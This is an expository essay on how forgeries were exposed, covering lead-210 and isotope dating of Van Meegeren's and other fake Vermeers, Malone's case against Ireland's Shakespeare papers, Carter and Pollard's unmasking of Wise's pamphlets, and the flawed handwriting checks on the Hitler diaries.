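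Keisch and his colleagues measured lead-210 indirectly by counting polonium-210, a short-lived product of lead-210 that has the same activity in all but very fresh lead. They dissolved the paint in acid, let the polonium plate onto a silver disc, and put the disc in a detector that registered only about one stray count in 1000 minutes. Then they collected the radium on a speck of barium sulfate and counted it two weeks later. By 1970 they needed only 20 milligrams of paint. A sample of that size from the *Emmaus* would have produced two or three polonium counts an hour.

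### The dated samples

To calculate a painting's age from the equation, we need P(0), the activity of its lead-210 when the lead left the smelter. Nobody can measure P(0) in an old painting, so Keisch and colleagues measured ores, lead metal and white paint of known date to see how much P(0) varied.

It varied enormously. Twelve ores ranged from almost nothing to 170 disintegrations per minute per gram of lead. Smelters had also removed the radium unevenly, so that the ratio of the original lead-210 to the remaining radium ran from about 6 to more than 1000. With so much uncertainty about both, the chemists gave up on calculating exact ages and asked only whether a paint was old or modern. A few of their samples show the difference:

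| Sample | Date | Lead-210 | Radium-226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian portrait | 1600 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| American portrait by Claypoole | 1746 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| French portrait | 1830–40 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| French cavalry scene | 1880 | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| English white lead | 1930 | 3.2 | 0.08 |
| Dutch Cremnitz white | 1965 | 36 | 0.05 |

All 35 samples of twentieth-century artists' white had more lead-210 activity than radium activity, usually more than ten times as much. In the ten samples from the eighteenth century or earlier, the two were about equal, within measurement error. Ten is a small sample, but Keisch later wrote that hundreds of samples had shown the same pattern. Paintings from the early nineteenth century are harder to date this way. The errors on the French portrait of the 1830s are large enough that its two readings could be equal, so the test could not reliably tell a painting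 of that date from a Vermeer.

The chemists also corrected the readings for decay to find each sample's activity when it was new. The most common value was about 16, and the highest were between 100 and 200.

### The result for the "Emmaus"

Keisch then tried the method on Van Meegeren's pictures. The readings usually quoted from Keisch (1968), in *Dating works of art through their natural radioactivity*, for the *Supper at Emmaus* are 8.5 for lead-210 and 0.8 for radium. The excess is therefore 7.7. If the paint were 300 years old, that excess would be what remained after more than thirteen halvings, and the starting value would have been

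P(0) = 0.8 + 7.7 × e^(0.0315 × 300) ≈ 98,000

If the paint were 30 years old, the starting value would have been

P(0) = 0.8 + 7.7 × e^(0.0315 × 30) ≈ 21

A value of 21 is ordinary, but the other figure is about 500 times the highest the chemists had found in any sample. The calculation has since become a classroom exercise. *Den falske Vermeer*, a Danish teaching text by Grøn, uses the case to teach differential equations.

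The *Emmaus* is unlikely to be a Vermeer painted with lead from an unusually uranium-rich ore. Some lead ores contain a few percent uranium, but a starting value of 98,000 would need more than 5 percent. Keisch and colleagues also point out that the uranium in the richest ores was unevenly distributed, so miners would presumably have removed most of it when they cleaned the ore for smelting. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact readings. Paint with only 2.0 for lead-210 and 0.1 for radium would still have needed a starting value of about 24,000 to be 300 years old.

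Gypsum, a common ingredient in painting grounds, is a more realistic source of error, because it interferes with the radium measurement and can make old paint look modern. When the chemists mixed 10 percent of it into white lead, the apparent radium fell to about a quarter of its true value. In the *Emmaus*, though, the radium reading was less than a tenth of the lead-210 reading, and the lead-210 alone was more than twice as active as in any of the ten old samples. Modern white paint added by a restorer could also give a false result, but Bredius had praised the picture for being unrestored.

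The test is less precise than Keisch's booklet suggests. Keisch wrote that every supposed Van Meegeren he tested had paint no more than 30 or 40 years old. But if the white lead in the *Emmaus* started at 200, the top of the observed range, it could have been about a century old when he measured it. Even then, it would be two hundred years too recent for Vermeer, which would rule out Decoen's theory that the *Emmaus* was genuine without relying on anything Van Meegeren told the police.

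### The two Washington "Vermeers"

The figures quoted from the 1968 paper include those for two pictures that appeared to be old. A "Lacemaker" had values of 1.5 for lead-210 and 1.4 for radium, and a laughing girl had 5.2 and 6.0. Vermeer's *Lacemaker* is in the Louvre and his *Officer and Laughing Girl* is in New York, so the titles alone are not enough to identify the pictures Keisch sampled. But the National Gallery of Art owned a *Lacemaker* and a *Smiling Girl*, both from Andrew Mellon's collection.

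Keisch reproduced the Washington pair in his booklet. According to the caption, a series of tests, including some described in the booklet, had shown that the paintings were "fairly old", but some of their materials were not typical of Vermeer and scholars now thought a follower had painted them. Keisch almost certainly used the lead-210 test on these two, because it is the only new method in the booklet that he presents as already able to date an old picture. Some doubt remains because the caption gives no readings and doesn't name the tests.

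The readings for the "Lacemaker", 1.5 and 1.4, are identical to those for "painting B", which the 1967 paper describes as fictitious. Perhaps the paper used a real measurement for its example, or perhaps someone later confused the two. Even if the quoted figures are wrong, the caption is evidence that the Washington pictures tested as old.

The National Gallery of Art now dates both *The Lacemaker* and *The Smiling Girl* to about 1925 and catalogues them as the work of an imitator. It traces *The Lacemaker* back only to a Captain Harold Wright, who sold it to Duveen in August 1927, and *The Smiling Girl* only to an unnamed private collection on the Lower Rhine in 1926. Wilhelm Valentiner, who published both as Vermeers in 1928, admitted that "to hear almost every year of a newly discovered Vermeer may cause suspicion". Wheelock notes that neither Valentiner nor any other Vermeer scholar asked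 for a technical examination when the paintings appeared.

If Keisch did test this pair, the lead-210 test failed to detect two forgeries. Ordinary white lead from the 1920s can't explain the readings. Among the dated samples, the original lead-210 was always at least five or six times as active as the radium left after smelting. In paint with a radium reading of 1.4, the lead-210 would have started at about 8 and still been about 3 after some forty years, twice the figure quoted for the "Lacemaker". The mismatch is larger for the laughing girl.

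The most likely explanation is that the samples contained older paint. Both pictures were painted over old ones that had been partly scraped away, and any white lead left underneath would correctly test as old. Keisch's booklet describes a restorer taking samples from the edge of a painting, where a forger might well leave the old ground in place. Nobody seems to have recorded which layer the Washington samples came from, so this explanation is an inference. It would require at least five-sixths of the lead in the "Lacemaker" sample to be old, assuming the forger's own white lead had a typical starting value of 16 and the errors were like those in the 1967 example.

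Earth pigments may have contributed to the laughing girl's radium reading of 6.0. The highest reading for any dated white lead in the 1967 paper is 3.9. Keisch and colleagues had warned that some natural mineral pigments are radioactive enough to make modern paint look old, and the Washington *Smiling Girl* has an ochre-yellow dress. But they also found that such contamination hardly mattered in samples with more than about 30 percent lead.

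A forger could also have made white lead from old metal, such as pipes or roofing, whose lead-210 had decayed long before. The test would then correctly show old lead in a new painting. But the three samples of old metal in the 1967 paper, which include Roman lead and a sixteenth-century English pipe, all had readings below 0.1. White lead made from such metal would not give a reading of 1.4 or 6.0.

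Van Meegeren also painted the *Emmaus* on a reused canvas, and an X-ray in Keisch's booklet shows traces of the earlier picture. A sample that included the older paint might have made the *Emmaus* look old. An old reading is therefore only weak evidence that a picture on a reused canvas is genuine, though a modern reading is still strong evidence that it isn't.

The old result may have delayed the discovery that the Washington pictures were modern. The Gallery still catalogued them as Vermeers in 1968. In 1975 it listed them under "Follower of Vermeer", the label Keisch's caption also uses, which usually means a painter of about the same period. Accounts differ on when the Gallery changed its mind. Artnet News' *The National Gallery of Art Just Discovered That One of Its Four …* says a 1973 study proved them forgeries, while Bailey's *Tests reveal secrets of four Vermeer paintings* (2022)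 says the Gallery rejected them as Vermeers in the 1980s. The 1975 catalogue shows that the Gallery had already stopped attributing them to Vermeer, so Bailey's date may refer to when it reattributed them from a follower to a modern imitator.

The forger's modern pigments were the clearest evidence that the pair were forgeries. The Gallery had also commissioned Hermann Kühn to analyse the pigments and binders of thirty Vermeers, and later examiners could compare the pair's materials with his results.

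### Lead isotopes and radiocarbon

Even a correct lead-210 result cannot identify a painter, because lead used by a pupil of Vermeer or by a copyist working in 1750 would also pass the test.

Keisch hoped to learn more from the stable isotopes of lead, which are atoms of different weights that do not decay. Lead has four, and three of them are end products of radioactive chains, so their proportions depend on the history of the ore and can indicate the region where it was mined. White lead with the isotope pattern of Australian ore, for example, cannot come from a seventeenth-century painting, because nobody made the pigment from Australian lead until the nineteenth century. Keisch and Callahan (1976), in *Lead isotope ratios in artists' lead white*, measured more than 400 samples dating from the thirteenth century onwards and found that the ratios varied with date and place.

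According to Wheelock, measurements showed that the lead in the Washington pair came from a different time and place than the lead in Vermeer's paintings. This is evidence that Vermeer did not paint the pair, but weaker evidence that they are modern. If the samples also included paint from the old pictures underneath, the lead could have come from another seventeenth-century painter's work.

Paolo D'Imporzano, Katrien Keune and colleagues have since made the comparison much finer by analysing 77 well-dated paintings by 27 Dutch artists. Art History News' *Lead White to help Date Dutch Paintings?* reprints their abstract. The source of the lead changed at the start, middle and end of the seventeenth century, and they connect the changes with events such as the English Civil War. A sample may therefore help to date a painting within the century, which lead-210 cannot do.

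D'Imporzano and the geochemist Gareth Davies later tested eight undisputed Vermeers. VU Amsterdam's *Vermeer in the lab* (2025) reports that the lead in them came from England, probably Derbyshire, and that many other Dutch painters used the same source. The two researchers also tested the paint that covered a Cupid in Vermeer's *Girl Reading a Letter at the Window*. Its lead differed slightly from the lead in the rest of the picture but still fell within the range for seventeenth-century Dutch white, so they could not date the overpaint exactly.

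It is therefore easy to give an isotope match too much weight. When Christie's sold a *Saint Praxedis* in 2014, the auction house supported its attribution to Vermeer by citing a close isotope match with another of his paintings. This argument depends on a painter's white lead having the same isotope ratios from one picture to the next, but other measurements show that the ratios can vary within one artist's work. Paintings by two artists who bought white lead from the same supplier could also match.

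The attribution of the Gallery's *Girl with a Flute* is disputed, even though nobody suspects a modern forgery. Curators and scientists examined the painting during the pandemic closure of 2020–21 and found green earth in the shadows of the face, a habit they associate with Vermeer. But Vermeer began his pictures with quick, broad strokes and then smoothed the surface, and this painter did the reverse. They concluded that the painter was someone close to Vermeer, perhaps a pupil, though no record of a pupil survives. The Rijksmuseum disagreed and showed the picture as a Vermeer in 2023. Both museums accepted that the materials were of the right period, so their disagreement was about whether the technique was Vermeer's.

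Radiocarbon dating can also estimate a painting's age, but it tests the binder instead of the pigment. Linseed oil comes from flax, which takes in carbon-14 from the air while it grows. Nuclear weapons tests sharply increased the amount in the atmosphere from the mid-1950s, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that objects made after 1963 contain significantly more of it. Van Meegeren died in 1947, so his paintings predate this increase, and without it the method has trouble telling the 1660s from the 1930s. His resin would also distort the result, because its makers obtained phenol largely from coal, which has no carbon-14 left. His paint might therefore appear to be thousands of years old.

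Radiocarbon dating works well for later forgeries. Artnet News reported that researchers from Switzerland, Germany and the United States tried it on *Village Scene with Horse and Honn & Company Factory*, a known fake that bears the date 1866. They dated a canvas fibre and a tiny chip of paint separately. The canvas was old enough for the supposed date, but the paint's binder contained carbon from the bomb tests, so the forger had painted on a reused canvas after 1950.

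## Ireland's Shakespeare papers and Wise's pamphlets

Radiocarbon exposed the false village scene because its paint was newer than its canvas. A document forger has an easier task because he can write on old paper, so only the ink is new. In December 1794 William Henry Ireland, who was about nineteen, forged a deed between Shakespeare and the actor John Heminges on one side and a Michael Fraser and his wife on the other. He wrote it on parchment cut from an old deed in the London law office where he worked, using an ink that looked ancient once he had heated the sheet over a candle. He copied Shakespeare's signature from a facsimile of a genuine mortgage deed in a 1790 edition, and attached a seal torn from another early document.

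His father, Samuel Ireland, was an engraver who collected relics and had searched Stratford for Shakespeare's papers. At one house the tenant told him, as a joke, that he had just burned a pile of them. The son later said he began forging to please his father. Samuel took the deed to the Heralds' Office, which approved it as genuine. A few days later Sir Frederick Eden examined the seal and saw a quintain, a target for lance practice. Those present concluded that Shakespeare had chosen it as a pun on his own name.

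William Henry said the deed came from the trunk of a gentleman, "Mr H.", who did not want his name known. Over the following months he produced a promissory note, letters to and from the Earl of Southampton, a letter from Queen Elizabeth, and a love letter to "Anna Hatherrewaye" with a lock of hair. He also produced a profession of faith that made Shakespeare a Protestant, a manuscript of *King Lear*, some leaves of "Hamblette", and two unknown plays, *Vortigern and Rowena* and *Henry II*. Worried that a descendant of Shakespeare might claim the papers, he forged a deed in which Shakespeare left them to an earlier William Henry Ireland, who had saved him from drowning in the Thames.

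### The believers

From February 1795, Samuel invited literary men to see the papers. Joseph Warton and Samuel Parr, both respected scholars, heard him read the profession of faith aloud and declared it superior to anything in the English liturgy. James Boswell, the biographer of Samuel Johnson, knelt to kiss the relics. Henry James Pye, the poet laureate, and the editor James Boaden were among those who testified publicly that they believed the papers were genuine.

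Shakespeare's admirers had been waiting for a find like Ireland's. Would-be biographers had searched for his private papers for most of the eighteenth century and found only scraps and legends. The new papers showed him as pious, affectionate, grateful to his patron and in favour with the queen, which is roughly what his admirers would have wished.

Some believers gave reasons unrelated to taste. Colonel Francis Webb argued that the papers must be genuine because the paper was old and nobody in Shakespeare's day had a motive to forge such things. But a later forger could write on old paper, as William Henry had. Walley Chamberlain Oulton thought there were too many papers for one forger to have produced. But an industrious forger could have produced them all, which would also explain why the papers found in the trunk kept matching what visitors to William Henry's father hoped to see.

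### Malone's "Inquiry"

Edmond Malone, the leading Shakespeare scholar of the time, had edited the 1790 edition from which Ireland copied the signature. He refused to view the papers at the Irelands' house in case his visit lent them credit. Samuel published most of them, with facsimiles, on 24 December 1795, and Malone worked from that volume. One reading convinced him that the papers were forged, and he noted his main objections within an hour. His *Inquiry into the Authenticity of Certain Miscellaneous Papers and Legal Instruments* (1796) sets them out in more than four hundred pages.

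Malone began with Mr H., the papers' supposed owner. Samuel Ireland had asked in his preface what use critics and antiquaries were if they could not judge a paper without knowing who owned it. Malone replied with the practice of the Prerogative Court, which dealt with wills. Anyone who produced an unexpected will there first had to explain where he had found it and how long he had held it. A good answer entitled the will to a reading but did not prove it genuine. The owner's name mattered because it would lead to facts that others could check, such as where he lived and from whom he had inherited the papers. Malone then waived the point and turned to the papers themselves.

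The spelling was the easiest part of the forgeries to attack. Ireland had made his English look old by doubling consonants and adding a final *e* wherever he could, so the queen's forged letter has "ande", "forre" and "Londonne". Malone had read a thousand or more deeds and other manuscripts from the reign of Henry IV onwards, and had not seen "and" with a final *e* in any of them. He printed specimens of English from Chaucer to the 1590s to show that the spelling belonged to no period, and a table comparing the queen's genuine spellings with the forged ones. The forged letter also has "Leycesterre" for the Earl of Leicester, her favourite for thirty years. He signed himself "Leycester", and she must have read his name almost daily.

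Arguments of this kind assume that something the critic has never seen did not exist, and a few of Malone's were shaky. After writing that no one spelled Hampton as "Hamptowne", he found that a clerk had written "Hamptown Court" in 1562, and he admitted this in a footnote. In his table he counts "bee" for "be" against the forged letter, but a letter of the queen's that he prints as genuine opens with "Bee". He anticipated such problems, writing that even if only one objection in four held, the paper was still a forgery.

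Malone treated vocabulary the same way. The queen "complements" Shakespeare on his verses and wants his actors to come and "amuse" her. Malone could find no Elizabethan who used "complement" as a verb, and in a French dictionary of 1611, to amuse someone still meant to make him muse or to delay him with talk. In the love letter, Shakespeare compares Anna to a tall cedar that shelters smaller plants, but England had no cedars until the 1660s, and a cedar's shade kills what grows beneath it.

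Malone's best find was in the letter to Southampton, where Shakespeare supposedly says that gratitude cherishes sweet nature and lulls the calm breast to soft repose. William Warburton, an eighteenth-century editor, had thought that a line was missing from a speech in *Antony and Cleopatra* and made one up about lulling wearied nature to a sound repose. Malone suggested ironically that Shakespeare had foreseen Warburton. More likely, the forger had read a modern edition and picked up a phrase that Shakespeare never wrote. The echo is loose enough that it could be chance, though that would be an odd coincidence.

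Checking the handwriting took less learning, because genuine examples survived. Malone counted six errors in the queen's signature. It is too small for the late 1580s, since her writing grew as she aged, and it slopes where hers stands upright. The flourish beneath her name also formed the bottom stroke of the *E*, but Ireland misplaced it and produced an *F*. He had no model for the rest of the letter, so he made up a hand. He also made one up for Southampton's reply, which he wrote with his left hand, not knowing that letters by the earl existed. Samuel's friends admired the reply's style, though not its penmanship. Malone printed part of a genuine Southampton letter beside it. He also judged, correctly, that the same person had written a receipt signed in Heminges's name, in which some letters lean one way and some the other.

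Shortly after Samuel's volume came out, a neighbour, Albany Wallis, found a real Heminges signature on a deed, and it looked nothing like Ireland's. William Henry soon produced more Heminges signatures that matched the real one and said there had been two actors of that name. Supporters likewise promised a new deed to prove that Shakespeare had led a company of actors by 1588. As long as William Henry could produce new papers to answer objections, the papers' agreement with one another was no evidence that they were genuine.

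In several places the forger had copied Malone's mistakes. In 1776 Malone and his fellow editor George Steevens had traced the three signatures on Shakespeare's will and read one of them as "Shakspeare", with an *a* in the second syllable. About 1793 an anonymous correspondent persuaded Malone that the *a* was a slip of a trembling hand, and a newly recovered deed of 1613 confirmed that Shakespeare wrote "Shakspere". Nearly all of Ireland's papers have the *a*. When Malone's engraver needed a pattern for an *r* for the 1790 facsimile, Malone gave him the nearest old manuscript, which used a German form of the letter. That *r* appears in the forged letter to Southampton. Malone remarked that he and Steevens could not have laid a better trap on purpose.

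Malone overstated this when he said that the *a* alone proved the papers false. He knew only a few signatures, all from the last years of Shakespeare's life, and Shakespeare might have spelled his name differently in 1589. The German *r* is stronger evidence, because it had no connection with Shakespeare until Malone's engraver put it there. Forgers and experts learn from the same books, which helped Malone in this case because he knew which parts of his own book were wrong.

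### Dates and legal forms

The queen's letter has no date, but its contents limit when it could have been written. In it, she asks Shakespeare to bring his actors to Hampton Court for the holidays, when Leicester will be there. Shakespeare can hardly have reached London before 1586. Leicester left for the Netherlands in December 1585, spent most of the next two years abroad, and died in September 1588. That left Malone with two possible periods, from November 1586 to June 1587 and from December 1587 to September 1588. The Privy Council met wherever the queen was living, so its registers show where she was. She spent both Christmases at Greenwich and was not at Hampton Court in either period. The letter is also addressed to Shakespeare at the Globe theatre, which did not yet exist. Malone thought the Globe was built in about 1594, but historians now say 1599.

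Other papers also contain anachronisms. In one, the actor John Lowin is rewarded for his good services and fine playing before Leicester, who died in 1588. Lowin would have been twelve at most, since a portrait in Oxford gives his birth year as 1576. In a note dated 1589, Shakespeare thanks Heminges for his trouble at the Globe, which had not yet been built.

A visitor to the exhibition noticed that a paper connected with Leicester was dated 1590, two years after the earl's death. William Henry wanted to burn it, but Samuel thought that someone might have misdated it later, and the two of them tore the date off. This was almost certainly the receipt that Malone saw, which is missing a corner just after the words "in the year of Christ". Malone supposed that mice had eaten the corner. Removing the year did not help, since the mention of Leicester was enough to date the receipt.

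Ireland worked in a law office, yet his legal and financial forms were as wrong as his spelling. The 1589 note begins, in modern fashion, with a promise to pay one month from the date. Malone used the account book of Philip Henslowe, an Elizabethan theatre manager, to show how actors wrote such notes. They first acknowledged the loan and then said when they would repay it, either on demand or on a named day. The sum in the forged note is five pounds and five shillings, exactly five guineas, though guineas did not yet exist. Supporters of the papers found old accounts containing similar sums. Malone granted that such figures must sometimes occur by chance and asked only that readers consider this one along with everything else in the paper. The receipts also give their totals in Arabic numerals, whereas he had found Roman numerals in several hundred accounts of the period.

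The objections based on dates and places are stronger than those based on language. A reader who distrusted Malone's memory for spelling, or his belief that no Elizabethan complimented anyone, could still check the registers to see where the queen was. The clerks who kept the registers had no interest in Shakespeare, and the forger had never seen their records.

### "Vortigern" and the confession

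Richard Brinsley Sheridan, the manager of the Drury Lane theatre, had agreed to stage *Vortigern* with John Philip Kemble, a leading actor, in the main part. It opened on 2 April 1796, two days after Malone's book came out. The audience seemed content at first, then began to laugh, and at one point the performance stopped until order returned. When an actor announced that the play would run again, the audience was in uproar until the management replaced it with something else, so *Vortigern* ran for only one night.

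The audience had judged the play's style, though hardly independently. Many of them must have known of Malone's book, and Ireland blamed both a "Malone faction" and Kemble for the failure. But the play was also harder to pass off than the profession of faith, because everyone in Drury Lane knew what a Shakespeare play sounded like. Warton and Parr had almost nothing to compare a prayer with, since, as Malone pointed out, Shakespeare's only known prose outside the plays was two dedications and a plot summary. Van Meegeren did well with biblical scenes for a similar reason, after failing to sell his interiors.

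Boaden, who had changed his mind since testifying for the papers, had made a related argument in January. He said that if the *Lear* manuscript was Shakespeare's original and the printed text was the actors' revision, then the actors were the great poets and Shakespeare could not count ten syllables. This too is a judgment of style, and a sound one, because it compares two versions of the same lines. The reader does not have to decide what Shakespeare might have written on a subject he never treated.

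William Henry confessed to his sisters, his mother and Wallis, and then in a pamphlet. His father, Samuel, did not believe him, maintaining that his son lacked the ability to write the papers and that Shakespeare had written them. Samuel attacked Malone for settling a literary question by comparing handwriting instead of relying on taste, much as Hofstede de Groot would later defend judging by eye against chemical tests. Steevens suspected father and son of staging a quarrel to protect Samuel. Samuel died in 1800 still under suspicion, and his son's *Confessions* of 1805 did not clear him entirely. The British Museum acquired Samuel's papers in 1876. After they became available, at least one scholar who had blamed him, Clement Ingleby, was persuaded by them that he had been the victim.

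### Wise's early editions

Thomas J. Wise's forgeries contained real poems by Elizabeth Barrett Browning, Tennyson and Swinburne, so nobody laughed at the writing. Wise (1859–1937) was a London collector who began buying books as a schoolboy from the barrows in Farringdon Street. He became president of the Bibliographical Society and assembled the Ashley Library, now in the British Library. He also compiled the standard bibliographies of several Victorian poets, from which collectors learned what editions existed and how rare each was.

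Collectors pay most for the earliest printing of a work, but a forger who imitates a known first edition risks having the copy compared with a genuine one. The forger of the pamphlets invented editions instead, so no genuine copies existed for comparison, as The Spectator's *A True Detective Story* explained in 1934. He took a poem from a collected volume and had it printed as a separate pamphlet with an earlier date, as though the author had first had a few copies made for friends. The wording was also unlikely to expose him, because he could copy it directly from the published book.

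The most famous of these pamphlets was *Sonnets from the Portuguese*, Barrett Browning's love poems to her husband, Robert Browning. She published the poems in 1850, but the pamphlet is dated "Reading, 1847" and marked "not for publication". In 1894 the critic Edmund Gosse printed a story about its origin, in which Browning persuaded his wife to let her friend Mary Russell Mitford have the poems printed at Reading. Gosse got the story from an unnamed friend who claimed to have heard it from Browning. Copies sold at auction from 1901 for almost £100 on average. The highest price was £250, according to The Spectator (1937).

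Anyone who doubted such a pamphlet would have looked it up in Wise's own bibliographies. The Spectator wrote that people accepted his conclusions without question, sometimes even after other scholars had completely refuted them. Unlike Bredius, who certified a painting forged by someone else, Wise was vouching for his own forgeries. About fifty false first editions depended on him for their discovery, their place in the bibliographies, their provenance and most of their sales.

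### Carter and Pollard's "Enquiry"

John Carter and Graham Pollard, two young London booksellers, published *An Enquiry into the Nature of Certain Nineteenth Century Pamphlets* in 1934. They had started by noticing that expected evidence was missing. A poet who prints a few copies for her friends usually inscribes them, and the friends write their names in them and have them bound. The Spectator reports that Carter and Pollard could not trace one copy of the Reading sonnets that Barrett Browning had given away, or one with an early owner's mark or a binding of the period. Mitford's correspondence with her did not mention the printing. Browning also made clear in a letter first published in 1933 that he had not seen the sonnets until 1849, two years after he had supposedly urged his wife to print them.

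The text also offered a clue, though not to someone reading it for the poetry. The printers of the 1850 volume apparently worked from a manuscript, but if a printed version had existed since 1847, it would have been natural to send them a copy of it. This is weak evidence on its own, since a poet may have many reasons to make a fresh manuscript. The Browning letter is much stronger evidence, but it concerns only one pamphlet, and a determined believer could have said that Browning misremembered the year.

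The paper was harder to explain away. English mills made paper from rags until a shortage led them to adopt esparto, a Mediterranean grass, in about 1860, and later wood pulp broken down with chemicals. An examiner can tell these fibres apart under a microscope. Carter and Pollard worked out from the history of the trade that any book printed in England on paper with a large proportion of chemical wood must date from after 1874. The Reading sonnets, dated 1847, were printed on such paper. Zinc white in a Hals supported the same kind of argument, and paper later exposed the Hitler diaries too. The argument depends on getting the history of papermaking right, but the 1874 date could be wrong by many years and the pamphlet would still be false, because the gap is twenty-seven years.

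The type gave a second date, independent of the paper. In many older typefaces the top of the *f* overhangs the metal body beneath it and breaks easily. The *f* in the Reading sonnets had no overhang, and the question mark did not belong with the other letters. Simanaitis (2024) quotes an account in which the two men spent weeks going through type founders' specimen books before they found the typeface, which dated from 1883. The Spectator gives 1880, but either date means the typeface could not have been used in 1847.

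Many printers owned that typeface. The stray question mark was more useful because an accidental mixture of two founts was likely to exist in only one printing house. Pollard then noticed both features in an 1893 facsimile of Matthew Arnold's *Alaric at Rome*. Simanaitis relates that the facsimile included the names of its printers, Richard Clay and Sons, and of the man who had ordered it, Thomas J. Wise.

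Searches of libraries and auction records turned up about fifty suspicious pamphlets, including works by Rossetti and Thackeray. According to The Spectator, tests of the type and paper together proved that more than half were forgeries. These tests could not have caught every forgery. Esparto is evidence against a pamphlet dated 1855, and chemical wood against one dated 1870, but neither fibre would be out of place in one dated 1885. For the remaining pamphlets, Carter and Pollard relied on the fact that they too lacked early owners and had reached the market by the same route. This is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but weaker evidence than a microscope could provide about the sonnets.

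Malone's methods would have been useless against the Reading sonnets, because the spelling, vocabulary and sentiments are Barrett Browning's. A scholar who knew her work by heart would only have been more certain that she wrote them, as she did. The deception was in the pamphlet's claim about when and where it was printed. Testing the paper would not have exposed Ireland's forgeries, because his parchment really was old, and Colonel Webb had used its age to defend them. Malone had complained that Samuel did not record the watermarks, but on old sheets from a law office they would probably have been right. A forged Galileo would later pass laboratory tests as well. Evidence that either the text or the physical object was genuine did not establish that the other was.

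### The search for the printer's customer

Clay's had presumably filled the forger's orders without knowing what they were for, and its surviving records began only in 1911, so Carter and Pollard turned to the people who had sold the pamphlets. A South London bookseller had offered surprising numbers of them. He had been ten years old when the first ones appeared, and he said he had bought his stock cheaply from Wise before the First World War.

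The *Enquiry* pointed to Wise without calling him the forger, as Edwards notes in the *Literary Review*. Its reviewer in The Spectator still hoped that Wise would help identify the culprit by explaining where he had got his copies. Wise suggested Richard Herne Shepherd, an editor who had died before the series was complete. He also said some copies had come from Harry Buxton Forman, a respected editor of Keats and Shelley, who had died in 1917. In August 1934 Wise's wife wrote to an American collector on his behalf, saying that his lawyers had advised "dignified silence" and that prejudice ran all through the book. Her letter appears in University of Delaware Library's *Louise Wise, on behalf of Thomas J. Wise (1857-1937)*. Wise died in May 1937 without confessing. Carter and Pollard's *Thomas J. Wise* attributes at least 400 printings to him directly, counting ordinary ones as well as forgeries.

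The Spectator thought Forman must be innocent because he had openly questioned Gosse's story about the Reading sonnets and pressed him to name his informant. It reasoned that no one involved in the fraud would have done that. Fannie Ratchford, a librarian in Austin, Texas, later examined a letter of Wise's in which somebody had heavily crossed out a name. A reader's letter in The Spectator's *Wise work* credits her as the first to use an advanced American process to recover it. The name was Forman's, and scholars now regard him as Wise's partner.

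## The Hitler diaries

Konrad Kujau, who forged the Hitler diaries, was a Stuttgart dealer in Nazi memorabilia with a record of petty theft. He had no reputation like that of Wise, whose pamphlets collectors trusted because they trusted his bibliographies. People accepted Kujau's new forgeries because they kept checking them against his old ones.

Kujau started by smuggling souvenirs out of East Germany and found that a forged note connecting an old helmet with Hitler raised the helmet's price. He moved on to forging paintings, poems and letters, and sold many of them to a businessman named Fritz Stiefel. In the later 1970s he showed a diary to Stiefel, whom he had been supplying with forged Hitler manuscripts for years. According to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries*, Stiefel compared the diary with those manuscripts and accepted it as genuine.

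In January 1980 Stiefel showed the diary to Gerd Heidemann, a reporter for the Hamburg weekly *Stern*, and told him it came from a plane crash in East Germany. One of the planes evacuating Hitler's staff from Berlin had in fact crashed near the Czech border in April 1945, and Hitler's pilot later wrote that Hitler had lamented the loss of documents that would justify him to posterity. Heidemann found the crew's graves in the village of Börnersdorf, which confirmed the crash but not that the plane had carried a diary.

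A year later Heidemann reached Kujau, who called himself Fischer and said that his brother, an East German general, could get more volumes across the border. Heidemann and Thomas Walde, the head of *Stern*'s history department, bypassed their editors and went to the publisher's managers. The managers agreed to pay and not to show the diaries to any historian or forensic scientist until they had every volume. *Stern Presents Hitler's Diaries (April 1983)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the total as 9.3 million marks, then more than four million dollars, for 62 volumes. Heidemann carried the money in cash, brought back no receipts and kept much of it.

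### The contaminated comparison

By the spring of 1982 the company had more than two dozen volumes and wanted expert opinions to use against future critics. According to Harris's *Selling Hitler*, the fullest account of the affair, the diaries had to stay secret, so *Stern* staff cut one page from a volume about Rudolf Hess, the deputy who flew to Scotland in 1941. They added telegrams and other papers that Kujau had supplied with the diaries. Three men compared these papers with samples of Hitler's handwriting without being told about any diaries.

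| Examiner | Papers in question | Comparison samples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordway Hilton, retired from the New York police | Hess page; telegram to Admiral Horthy of Hungary | Three photocopies from the German Federal Archives; four originals from Heidemann's collection | Hitler wrote both |
| Hübner, Rhineland-Palatinate police | Photocopy of the Hess page; telegram to Franco; speech notes; letter to Göring | Five genuine documents from the Federal Archives | Hess page highly probable, the others almost certain |
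| Max Frei-Sulzer, retired from the Zurich police | Hess page; Horthy telegram | Originals in the Federal Archives; the same four from Heidemann; a dossier of copies he had compiled | No doubt that Hitler wrote both |

Kujau had forged all four of Heidemann's supposed originals, which were a note promoting a general to field marshal and three signed photographs. Harris found no sign that anyone had included them deliberately. Walde and a colleague had asked Heidemann for samples, and did not separate his from the archive's when they briefed Hilton.

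A handwriting comparison can show that the same person wrote two sets of papers. It can show that Hitler wrote the Hess page only if the samples are known to be his, and the examiner usually takes the client's word for that. Hilton noted that the signature on the Horthy telegram had the form typical of 1940, as seen on the photographs and the promotion note. The signatures matched because Kujau had forged them all. His fakes were in the reference set, much as Van Meegeren's were in Goodman's precedent class.

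Hilton also wrongly concluded that one person had written the Hess page and all seven samples, although three of the samples were Hitler's and four were Kujau's. Under the microscope, he saw that the cross-stroke of the *A* in "Adolf" slanted downward in the photocopies and ran level in the originals. He accepted the difference because signatures change and the originals bore dates at least four years later than the photocopies. That was a reasonable explanation, but the difference also separated the archive's samples from Heidemann's. If Hilton had first compared the samples with one another and asked where each came from, he might have found the problem before he examined the Hess page.

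The contamination doesn't explain Hübner's mistake, since all five of his samples were genuine. Harris suggests that he rushed a low-priority request, and he had little text to work with. Kujau also imitated Hitler's handwriting well, writing quickly and without the tremor of someone copying letter by letter. Hilton described the writing as free and natural. Henke, the archivist who had arranged the police examination, wrote in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* that the imitation "seemed to be a masterpiece".

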